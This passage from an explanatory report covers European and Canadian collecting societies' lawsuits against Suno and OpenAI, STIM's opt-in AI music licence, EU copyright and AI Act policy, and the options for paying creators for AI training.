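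Koda is aiming for a broader result than GEMA got. GEMA's claims and the Munich bans cover six pieces. Koda says it is suing on behalf of all its members, then about 52,000, and it wants a declaration concerning their repertoire. Suno has made this easier by saying in the American proceedings that its training data includes "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. A well-known Danish song is very likely to be among them.

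Koda still has to connect the training with Denmark. It can't use the German provision that let GEMA bring its American claim in Munich, so it needs another basis for asking a Danish court to judge copying in the United States.

Koda's claim that Suno made songs available could also be difficult to win. GEMA lost this point against Suno because a user might need 176 attempts to get "Atemlos". Koda may be able to avoid this problem because Suno also runs a streaming service with playlists and a searchable library of generated songs. If a user has published a near-copy of "Barbie Girl" there, anyone can play it without entering a prompt. Suno would probably blame that user, as it blamed users in the Munich case.

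One week after suing Suno, Koda welcomed the OpenAI ruling. Its legal and policy director, Nicky Trebbien, said in Koda's *Historic ruling* (2025) that the decision supported Koda's position against Suno. The decision supports the argument that a model can contain a copy, but it was about a chatbot and written lyrics. The July 2026 ruling is a much better precedent for Koda because it involves the same defendant, the same technology and probably much the same downloads from YouTube, though a Danish court doesn't have to follow it.

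Like GEMA, Koda supports its case with a forecast. Koda and IFPI Denmark, which represents record companies, commissioned a report from the consultancy HBS Economics. The report estimated that AI-generated music could cost the Danish music industry 6.9 billion kroner, or about €920 million, between 2025 and 2030. This forecast has the same weaknesses as Goldmedia's for Germany and France.

According to Wieduwilt's *Denmark's Koda sues Suno for copying Aqua's "Barbie Girl" and other hits*, Koda asked from the start for a higher court to hear its lawsuit against Suno because the case raised fundamental questions. The case is now before Denmark's Eastern High Court, which has not ruled.

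### Why did PRS for Music go to Denmark?

On 3 December 2026, Koda announced that the British society PRS for Music was joining its lawsuit. PRS, which has 190,000 members, is adding evidence about songs such as Oasis's "Wonderwall", Coldplay's "Fix You", Wham!'s "Last Christmas" and a-ha's "Take On Me", according to B.T.'s *Oasis og Coldplay bliver del af dansk AI-søgsmål mod musiktjeneste* (2026).

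PRS is an intervener, supporting Koda's case rather than bringing its own. *PRS for Music joins Koda's Suno lawsuit in Denmark* (Boles, 2026) reports that PRS called this the most effective way to enforce its members' rights. London was probably a less attractive place to sue after Getty lost its claim over the Stable Diffusion model. Joining Koda also saves PRS the cost of preparing its own case.

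"Take On Me" is the best-documented of the new songs. A musicologist compared it with a track from Suno and concluded that the track was beyond doubt a cover version, or alternatively an AI-generated plagiarism that showed Suno had trained on the song. The two societies commissioned this assessment for the lawsuit, so Suno will probably challenge it. The similarity between two recordings also doesn't show how often Suno produces such a result, and GEMA lost one of its claims for lack of such evidence.

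The song shows how international this repertoire is. The members of a-ha are Norwegian, and a British society has brought their song before a Danish court in a case against an American company.

The Canadian collecting society SOCAN sued Suno in the Federal Court on 2 September 2026, a month after the Munich ruling against the company. SOCAN alleges that Suno's output infringed at least 150 songs (B.T., *Endnu en musikorganisation sagsøger AI-selskab for at stjæle sange*, 2026). The ruling may have encouraged SOCAN, but SOCAN had probably been preparing the case for months, because collecting evidence on 150 songs takes time. Suno now faces about 20 lawsuits worldwide.

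### A Danish case against OpenAI

DPCMO, a collecting society for Danish press publishers, announced on 27 February 2026 that it was also taking OpenAI to court. According to *A united Danish media industry takes OpenAI to court* (Rønde, 2026), the Danish culture minister had appointed a mediator a year earlier, but OpenAI refused to take part and the mediator stepped down.

DPCMO is challenging OpenAI's copying of its members' articles for training, an issue GEMA left out of its case against the company. Part of DPCMO's argument is that its members had no chance to opt out before the summer of 2023, when Denmark introduced the text and data mining exception from the 2019 directive. If that is right, OpenAI could not use the Danish exception to justify earlier copying, including the copying for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

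Germany introduced the exception in 2021, so GEMA could not easily have made this clever argument. But the date of the Danish rule matters only if Danish law applies to the copying, and much of OpenAI's training took place in America.

### What does STIM's licence allow?

STIM, which represents more than 100,000 Swedish songwriters, composers and publishers, has issued what it calls the world's first collective AI licence for music. Its first AI customer was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up that lets people make covers and AI-generated songs.

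Stim's *License for AI services* allows an AI company to analyse the licensed works and train a model on them. Its users may then generate songs and, if the agreement permits, put them on streaming services. Large advertising campaigns and television, radio and film productions need a separate agreement.

STIM also requires a new licence whenever a company retrains its model or trains it further. GEMA's licensing scheme has no such rule, because its 30 percent would continue for as long as the service earned money. STIM's rule lets songwriters renegotiate with each new version, though a company that updates its model every few months may find this tiresome.

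Like GEMA, STIM believes a single payment for training is not enough. It wants money for the training, the service and later uses of the generated songs. STIM's published description of its licence gives no percentage, so outsiders can't tell whether Songfox pays more or less than the 30 percent GEMA asks for.

GEMA would collect the money for later uses directly from the streaming platform or hotel, while STIM makes the AI company responsible for ensuring that these third parties pay. STIM's approach is a weaker guarantee of payment but has a better legal basis, because an AI company can agree by contract to pay even for songs that contain nothing protected.

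STIM also requires the AI company to ensure that its output does not erode royalties for conventional music. It is hard to see how a start-up could do this once its users' songs are on Spotify. Streaming services generally divide a fixed share of their revenue according to what people play, so each play of an AI song leaves less for other songs. The company could keep generated songs off these services, but the licence is supposed to let users distribute them.

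### Can software tell whose song influenced the output?

STIM wants to pay songwriters according to how much their works influenced each generated song, so it requires its licensees to use attribution software from an approved provider. Its preferred provider is Sureel, whose technology can trace each output back to the human works behind it, according to *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, a STIM statement that CISAC published.

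In its advice to members on how it distributes the money, Stim calls attribution "a relatively new and untested method" and says that licensees will at first submit monthly analyses so that it can evaluate the technology. This is closer to GEMA's view that nobody can measure attribution yet than to Stim's launch statement, which promised revenues that people could audit in real time.

If the software proves unreliable, STIM will divide the output money according to how the AI service used each work in its training data. It divides the training money equally among all licensed works, so an unknown album track would earn as much from training as a worldwide hit. Under GEMA's approach, which uses indicators of what people listen to, the hit would earn much more.

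STIM's equal shares could make its licence harder to expand, because the writers of famous songs have the least reason to accept them.

STIM described its launch as a controlled test with two start-ups, Songfox and Sureel, and a deliberately limited repertoire. It has not published what Songfox pays or what songwriters have earned. The licence shows that a small company will accept these terms, but not that a company like Suno, which had already trained on nearly everything, would do the same.

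### Must songwriters opt in?

STIM normally licenses all its members' music together. It tells new members that exceptions for particular songs are not feasible, because administering them would use up money meant for songwriters and publishers. It has not taken this approach to AI licensing.

The first version of STIM's licence included only works whose writers and publishers the society had asked individually. Many of the recordings came from Cora Music, and the participants held the rights to both the songs and the recordings. GEMA's PLAI dataset also combines both sets of rights, but STIM's licence is open to song generators.

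In May 2026, STIM's members voted to create a separate category of rights for AI, which took effect on 1 June. According to Stim (2026), members can approve particular works for AI licences, approve none but leave STIM to monitor their rights, or withdraw the whole category and manage those rights themselves. Members who do nothing stay in the category, but STIM does not license their songs for AI.

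GEMA members have less control than STIM's, since they can't withhold individual songs. STIM's approach also avoids the dispute over whether an old contract covers AI, because a writer who has approved a song for AI training clearly knew about that use.

But asking permission for every song removes much of the convenience of a collecting society. Stim's *What should I do if I want my music to be included* says that, for the first version of the licence, all co-authors and the owner of the recording must consent. If half of all songwriters agreed, each deciding independently, a song with four writers, such as "36 Grad", would have a one in sixteen chance of getting all their consent, and the owner of the recording would still have to agree.

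That may be enough for a start-up that needs some good music it can use legally, but it is much less useful to a company that wants to train a model on most Swedish pop. STIM's rule also matters abroad, because GEMA presumably can't include a STIM member's song in its own AI licence without the writer's approval.

### Licence first or lawsuit first?

SACEM, which commissioned the Goldmedia study with GEMA, opted out of AI training on its members' behalf in October 2023 to encourage companies to take licences, according to the music distributor RouteNote. STIM has also reserved its repertoire, according to its *Reservation for text and data mining for use in artificial intelligence*. A reservation brings in no money by itself, but it gives AI companies in the EU a reason to buy a licence.

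CISAC, the umbrella organisation, can't sell an AI licence because it has no repertoire of its own. It has published the announcements of both GEMA's revenue share and STIM's opt-in licence, so it hasn't committed its members to either. According to Baldin, the Finnish society Teosto publicised the OpenAI ruling, but this was commentary rather than action.

Whether a society sues or licenses depends largely on whether the AI company wants a licence. Songfox did, so STIM had no need to sue it. GEMA says Suno ignored its requests, and Koda complains that it took a lawsuit to get Suno to pay for music at all, although Suno is not known to have paid Koda anything yet. STIM's licence does little to help a society facing a company that refuses to negotiate.

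Lawsuits and licensing can still make each other more effective. If courts make unlicensed training expensive, more companies will want a licence like STIM's. Courts can also use signed licences to help decide what Suno should have paid GEMA or Koda, and STIM's agreement with Songfox is one of the few with a collecting society. If the price was low because Songfox is small and the catalogue limited, Suno would have good reason to cite that agreement.

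## Why does GEMA also want new laws, and what are the alternatives to its licence?

GEMA wants new laws because its court victories cover only a few songs, depend on evidence that AI companies mostly control, and could lose much of their value if those companies train in countries with weaker copyright. When GEMA launched its training dataset in July 2026, its general counsel, Kai Welp, said that getting creators paid required court rulings, but "above all" a political framework.

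New laws would not necessarily favour GEMA's own licence. Lawmakers could instead introduce a payment that AI companies owe whether or not they sign a licence. That might bring in more money than GEMA's licence has so far, but it would give GEMA less say over the price.

### What GEMA can't get from a court

The two Munich rulings cover 14 songs between them, and GEMA would have to gather new evidence for each song it added.

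Both defendants admitted to training on the songs. If a company denied it, GEMA would have to prove it without seeing the training data, and Cornelißen points out that claimants can usually do that only if their work is recognisable in the output. GEMA would therefore have almost no evidence for a song that a model learned from but did not memorise.

Moving the training abroad causes a different problem, because German courts may then have to apply foreign law to it. A Munich court had to apply American law when GEMA sued Suno over training in the United States. Germany's justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, cited that ruling in a speech on 9 November 2026 and concluded that a rule covering only training would not go far enough.

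The EU's Court of Justice may not settle the matter soon either, because its Advocate General has advised it not to answer the questions about training in the Hungarian case against Google. Two more Hungarian cases on generative AI and copyright are pending before the court, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026).

### What GEMA asks of lawmakers

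GEMA's main demand, set out in its AI Charter, is that EU rules should apply to anyone who offers an AI system in the EU, or whose system affects people there, wherever the training took place. Such a rule would fill a gap in the Suno judgment, where the ban on storing the songs applies only to models on German servers.

Besides the disclosure and licensing duties in the charter, GEMA wants AI companies to find out which content they may use for free, and it opposes giving them any special protection from liability. Because a few large corporations dominate the market, it also wants the law to strengthen collective bargaining.

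A list of the works used in training would help GEMA a great deal by showing what a company had copied, but GEMA would still need to prompt the model to show which works it had memorised.

GEMA has also told the German parliament that collecting societies could play an important role in paying authors for output. Cornelißen notes that the societies would benefit from this role because they would deduct their administration costs from the new income.

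### What the AI Act already requires

The two AI Act duties that Suno cited in court, to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of training content, apply to providers of general-purpose AI models. The policy must include respecting reservations of use. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) describes what goes into the summary:

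- the large public datasets used, and a description of the private ones
- the names of the company's crawlers and when they collected material
- the top 10 percent of the web domains it scraped, or for small and medium-sized companies the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer

The Commission's AI Office supervises these duties, with enforcement powers from August 2026.

In summer 2025, GEMA and other cultural associations criticised the Commission's package for implementing the Act. GEMA complained that the package did not create transparency, left out many AI tools and did not require AI companies to engage with creators.

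GEMA's complaint about transparency is justified, at least for music. If a summary lists YouTube, GEMA knows where a developer got its recordings, but not whether "Forever Young" was among them. The Commission recommends that providers give rightsholders more details on request, but only for works on particular domains, and providers can refuse. GEMA also has a point about coverage, because a system that only makes songs may not count as a general-purpose model. In its third complaint, GEMA asks too much of the Act, which leaves licensing to copyright law.

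The Commission is finishing a study on a register of reservations that would use digital fingerprints to recognise a work wherever it appears. Such a register could solve GEMA's problem with lyrics on other people's websites. But CISAC, GEMA's umbrella organisation, has told the Commission that a central register would add "administrative and bureaucratic hurdles", according to Open Future's *Squaring the Copyright and AI Circle* (2026).

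### How far has the EU got?

The European Parliament adopted its resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) on 10 March 2026, by 460 votes to 71 with 88 abstentions (Lacourt, 2026, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*). The resolution is not binding, but if it became law, GEMA would get most of what it wants. Parliament wants EU copyright law to apply to every model on the EU market, wherever the developer trained it, and to keep models that don't comply off the market. It also asks the Commission to help set up voluntary collective licences for each sector.

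Parliament wants AI companies to itemise the protected works they used. If a company did not, courts would presume that it had used the works in question unless it proved otherwise. This presumption would resemble the GEMA presumption for music in bars and hotels, but would establish only that the company used a song. Under current law, the use could still be legal if nobody had validly reserved the rights.

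The Commission announced its own initiative on 13 May 2026. One aim is to make licensing easier between rightsholders and AI providers, according to Europalov's *Opphavsrettsmiljø for europeisk kreativitet og innovasjon* (2026). The Commission received 432 responses by 25 June and ran a second, more detailed consultation from 29 September to 3 November, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

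On 20 November, Germany and 14 other member states asked the Commission for a legislative proposal as soon as possible. GEMA's chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, called this a significant step against the "theft" of protected content (Schlinger, 2026, *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung*). On 1 December, members of the European Parliament adopted a recommendation to put human creativity first in the EU's planned AI strategy for culture. The vote was 21 to none with three abstentions, so it was almost certainly a committee vote (Schlinger, *Europaparlament will KI-Strategie der EU auf menschliche Kreativität ausrichten*).

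The Commission has not yet published a draft law. Its work programme lists a package that includes copyright, scheduled for the second quarter of 2027. Parliament and the member states then have to negotiate it. The 2019 copyright directive took almost five years from the Commission's proposal to the deadline for national laws. At that pace, new rules would apply from early 2032.

### Five ways to pay creators

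| Method | Who consents | Who sets the price | Who gets the money | What has to be proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licence | Each rightsholder | The rightsholder and the AI company | The rightsholder who signs | Nothing if the company is willing; infringement if it refuses |
| Voluntary collective licence | Members, through their contract with the society | The society and the AI company, subject to review | Members and those of partner societies | Nothing if the company is willing; infringement if it refuses |
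| Extended collective licence | Members, and non-members who do not object | The society and the AI company, subject to review | Members and non-members | Nothing if the company is willing; infringement if it refuses |
| Statutory right to remuneration | Nobody, unless the law lets rightsholders opt out | The law, or negotiations under rules in the law | Rightsholders, usually through societies | That the service is covered, not that it used a particular work |
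| Levy for a fund | Nobody | Lawmakers | Whoever the fund supports | Only the company's revenue |

Far more of those who responded to the Commission want licences than want a levy. Open Future, a think tank that campaigns for a levy, used a language model to sort the 432 responses, so its counts are rough. It found 125 for direct licensing, 76 for licensing through collecting societies and seven for a levy.

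Individual licences suit large rightsholders such as Universal, which can threaten an expensive lawsuit and offer a big catalogue. A songwriter with 40 songs can do neither. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?* argues that individual licences for training are unworkable because nobody can say what one work among billions is worth. It predicts that licensing will work better when a chatbot retrieves a particular page to answer a question, because that use is easier to trace and block.

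A voluntary collective licence like GEMA's means small rightsholders don't have to negotiate for themselves. But an AI company can still refuse to sign, as Suno did, and a collecting society can license only the rights it holds.

Extended collective licensing lets a society that represents enough rightsholders in a field also license the works of non-members, who can opt out. The Nordic countries have used this system for decades. The EU's 2019 directive lets other member states adopt it for uses on their own territory, and Germany did so in 2021. The European Parliament suggests a similar system for the press, in which a society is presumed to manage a publisher's rights unless the publisher prefers to license individually.

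Extended collective licences could help GEMA with songs for which one co-writer's signature is missing, but they would not make an unwilling company take a licence. Some creators also oppose them. Spain's culture ministry proposed such licences for AI training in November 2024 and withdrew the plan two months later after creators protested.

### Payment without permission

Under a statutory right to remuneration, the law allows the use and entitles rightsholders to payment for it. Germany has long done this for private copying. Anyone may copy a song for a friend, and the makers of copying devices and storage media pay collecting societies in return.

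The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich recommends a similar claim for AI training on material scraped from the web. In the long run, it would combine this claim with new exclusive rights for other uses. Until then, it would have AI developers pay a flat-rate levy.

The German government's proposal of November 2026 combines a payment required by law with voluntary licensing. AI providers would pay for generating content in the EU that competes with human works, and collecting societies would distribute the money only to rightsholders who release their works for training free of charge. Other rightsholders would have to negotiate their own licences. The government has not published the proposal, and no rate is publicly known.

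GEMA has reserved its members' works against text and data mining, so to collect the new payment it would presumably have to lift that reservation and stop charging for training. In return, it would get a legal claim to money from AI songs that contain nothing recognisable, which current law does not clearly give it. That might be a good exchange for the many songs that no model has memorised, but the writers of a memorised song such as "Atemlos" might do better with a licence or another lawsuit.

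A levy can also be separate from individual works. COMMUNIA, a network that campaigns for the public domain, and Creative Commons want a levy on commercial AI systems to finance a fund for the information that AI depends on. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) explicitly rejects a right to remuneration. Such a fund could benefit online encyclopaedias, libraries and archives, but songwriters might get little or nothing.

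Some AI companies would accept a levy in exchange for secure access to training data. The French company Mistral proposes a levy on commercial AI revenue to cover pre-training, with licences for fine-tuning and retrieving content. France Digitale, which represents French start-ups, asked the Commission to consider abolishing the opt-out and making compensation mandatory.

Parliament's resolution is an obstacle to these ideas. In it, Parliament opposes a global licence that would allow training in return for a flat-rate payment, and says rightsholders must be free to refuse and to set their price. The German proposal is more likely to meet that condition because rightsholders could stay out of it.

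### The case against making AI companies pay

Forty of the responses to the Commission, mostly from technology companies and business associations, opposed any new payment. Meta went further and called for an end to the opt-out.

Their main legal argument is that AI training takes information from works, such as patterns of rhyme and harmony, and nobody owns that information. *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026), by the American technology think tank ITIF, calls the distinction between input and output critical. If the law made companies pay for output in which no work is recognisable, they would be paying for competing with authors, not for copying their works.

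Parliament replies that generative AI imitates human works cheaply and in huge numbers, and that creators may give up as a result. Germany's culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, says creative diversity must not be a free raw material for the AI industry. The rightsholders' better argument is that the AI company, unlike a new band, had to copy millions of songs before it could compete. Competition alone is a weak reason to charge anyone, since a new band owes nothing to the bands whose listeners it wins over.

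The second objection is cost. The technology association CCIA Europe said that Parliament's resolution had "created legal uncertainty" (The Brussels Times, *Protect EU media and creatives from generative AI, says European Parliament*). Wham (2026) warned in *Copyright & AI*, on a website run by the same association, that compulsory but ineffective opt-out systems could make AI development much harder and more expensive. Even the German government acknowledges that new rules could raise the price of AI models or limit their availability. Customers would probably pay much of a levy.

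Small developers would find detailed disclosure particularly hard. Copyright needs no registration, so a start-up that has collected text from a million websites has no central list of owners to check. Rightsholders answer that only the developer knows what it collected, and that naming the works would not reveal a trade secret. Their argument is reasonable for recordings with a title and an artist, but much less so for anonymous forum posts.

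How much a payment would hurt a small company depends on how the payment is calculated. Under a hypothetical levy of 3 percent of sales, a start-up with €200,000 in sales would pay €6,000, and one with no sales would pay nothing. GEMA's minimum royalty, however, would apply even to a service without income.

The developer of an open model, which anyone can download, may earn nothing from it while other companies sell services based on it. If the fee were charged on commercial services instead of on training, those companies would pay it rather than the developer. CREATe, a British research centre, proposes that research and development should be free until a product reaches the market. This is fairer to open developers, but somebody would have to collect payments from many small services.

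Open Future supports payment but opposes a licence requirement for all training. It argues that such a requirement would make much of the public web unusable and put European developers at a disadvantage. Parliament's answer is to apply the same rules to foreign models sold in the EU. That would remove the disadvantage within the EU, but some foreign companies might then keep their best models out of Europe.

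Many rightsholders dislike compulsory payment too, because they would lose the right to say no. Open Future counted 49 responses, mostly from organisations of creators and performers, that put prior consent first.

### How would anyone divide the money?

A levy or statutory payment removes the need to prove which songs an AI company used, but somebody still has to decide which songwriters get the money.

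Researchers have tried using influence functions to estimate how a model's behaviour would change if a particular item in its training data counted for more or less. According to the Kluwer Copyright Blog, these methods do not yet work at the scale of modern training data. Training one model on another's output makes the original works even harder to trace. STIM is still testing its attribution software.

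Payments would first have to be divided among music, books, journalism, pictures and everything else in the training data. A single levy has the advantage of limiting the total, however many groups have a claim. But the collecting societies would still have to agree on their shares, and much of the training data belongs to people who are not in any society.

GEMA would then have to divide the music share. If it received €10 million and split it equally among the 35.78 million works it attributes to its members, each work would earn 28 cents before deductions. If it divided the money by plays instead, a song with 0.01 percent of all plays would earn €1,000, and most songs would earn almost nothing. Neither method is a good measure of what the model learned from each song.

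Paying by popularity would also mean that a GEMA member who had a hit with a song made partly with AI could collect a large share of the money meant to compensate others for the effects of AI.

Rijo (2026) reports in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* that licensing pays rightsholders, who are not necessarily the people who write the songs. When a publisher signs an AI deal, what the songwriter receives depends on the publishing contract. Open Future therefore wants a right to payment that authors cannot sign away. GEMA pays authors as well as publishers, so its licence would protect songwriters better than most individual deals if AI companies signed it.
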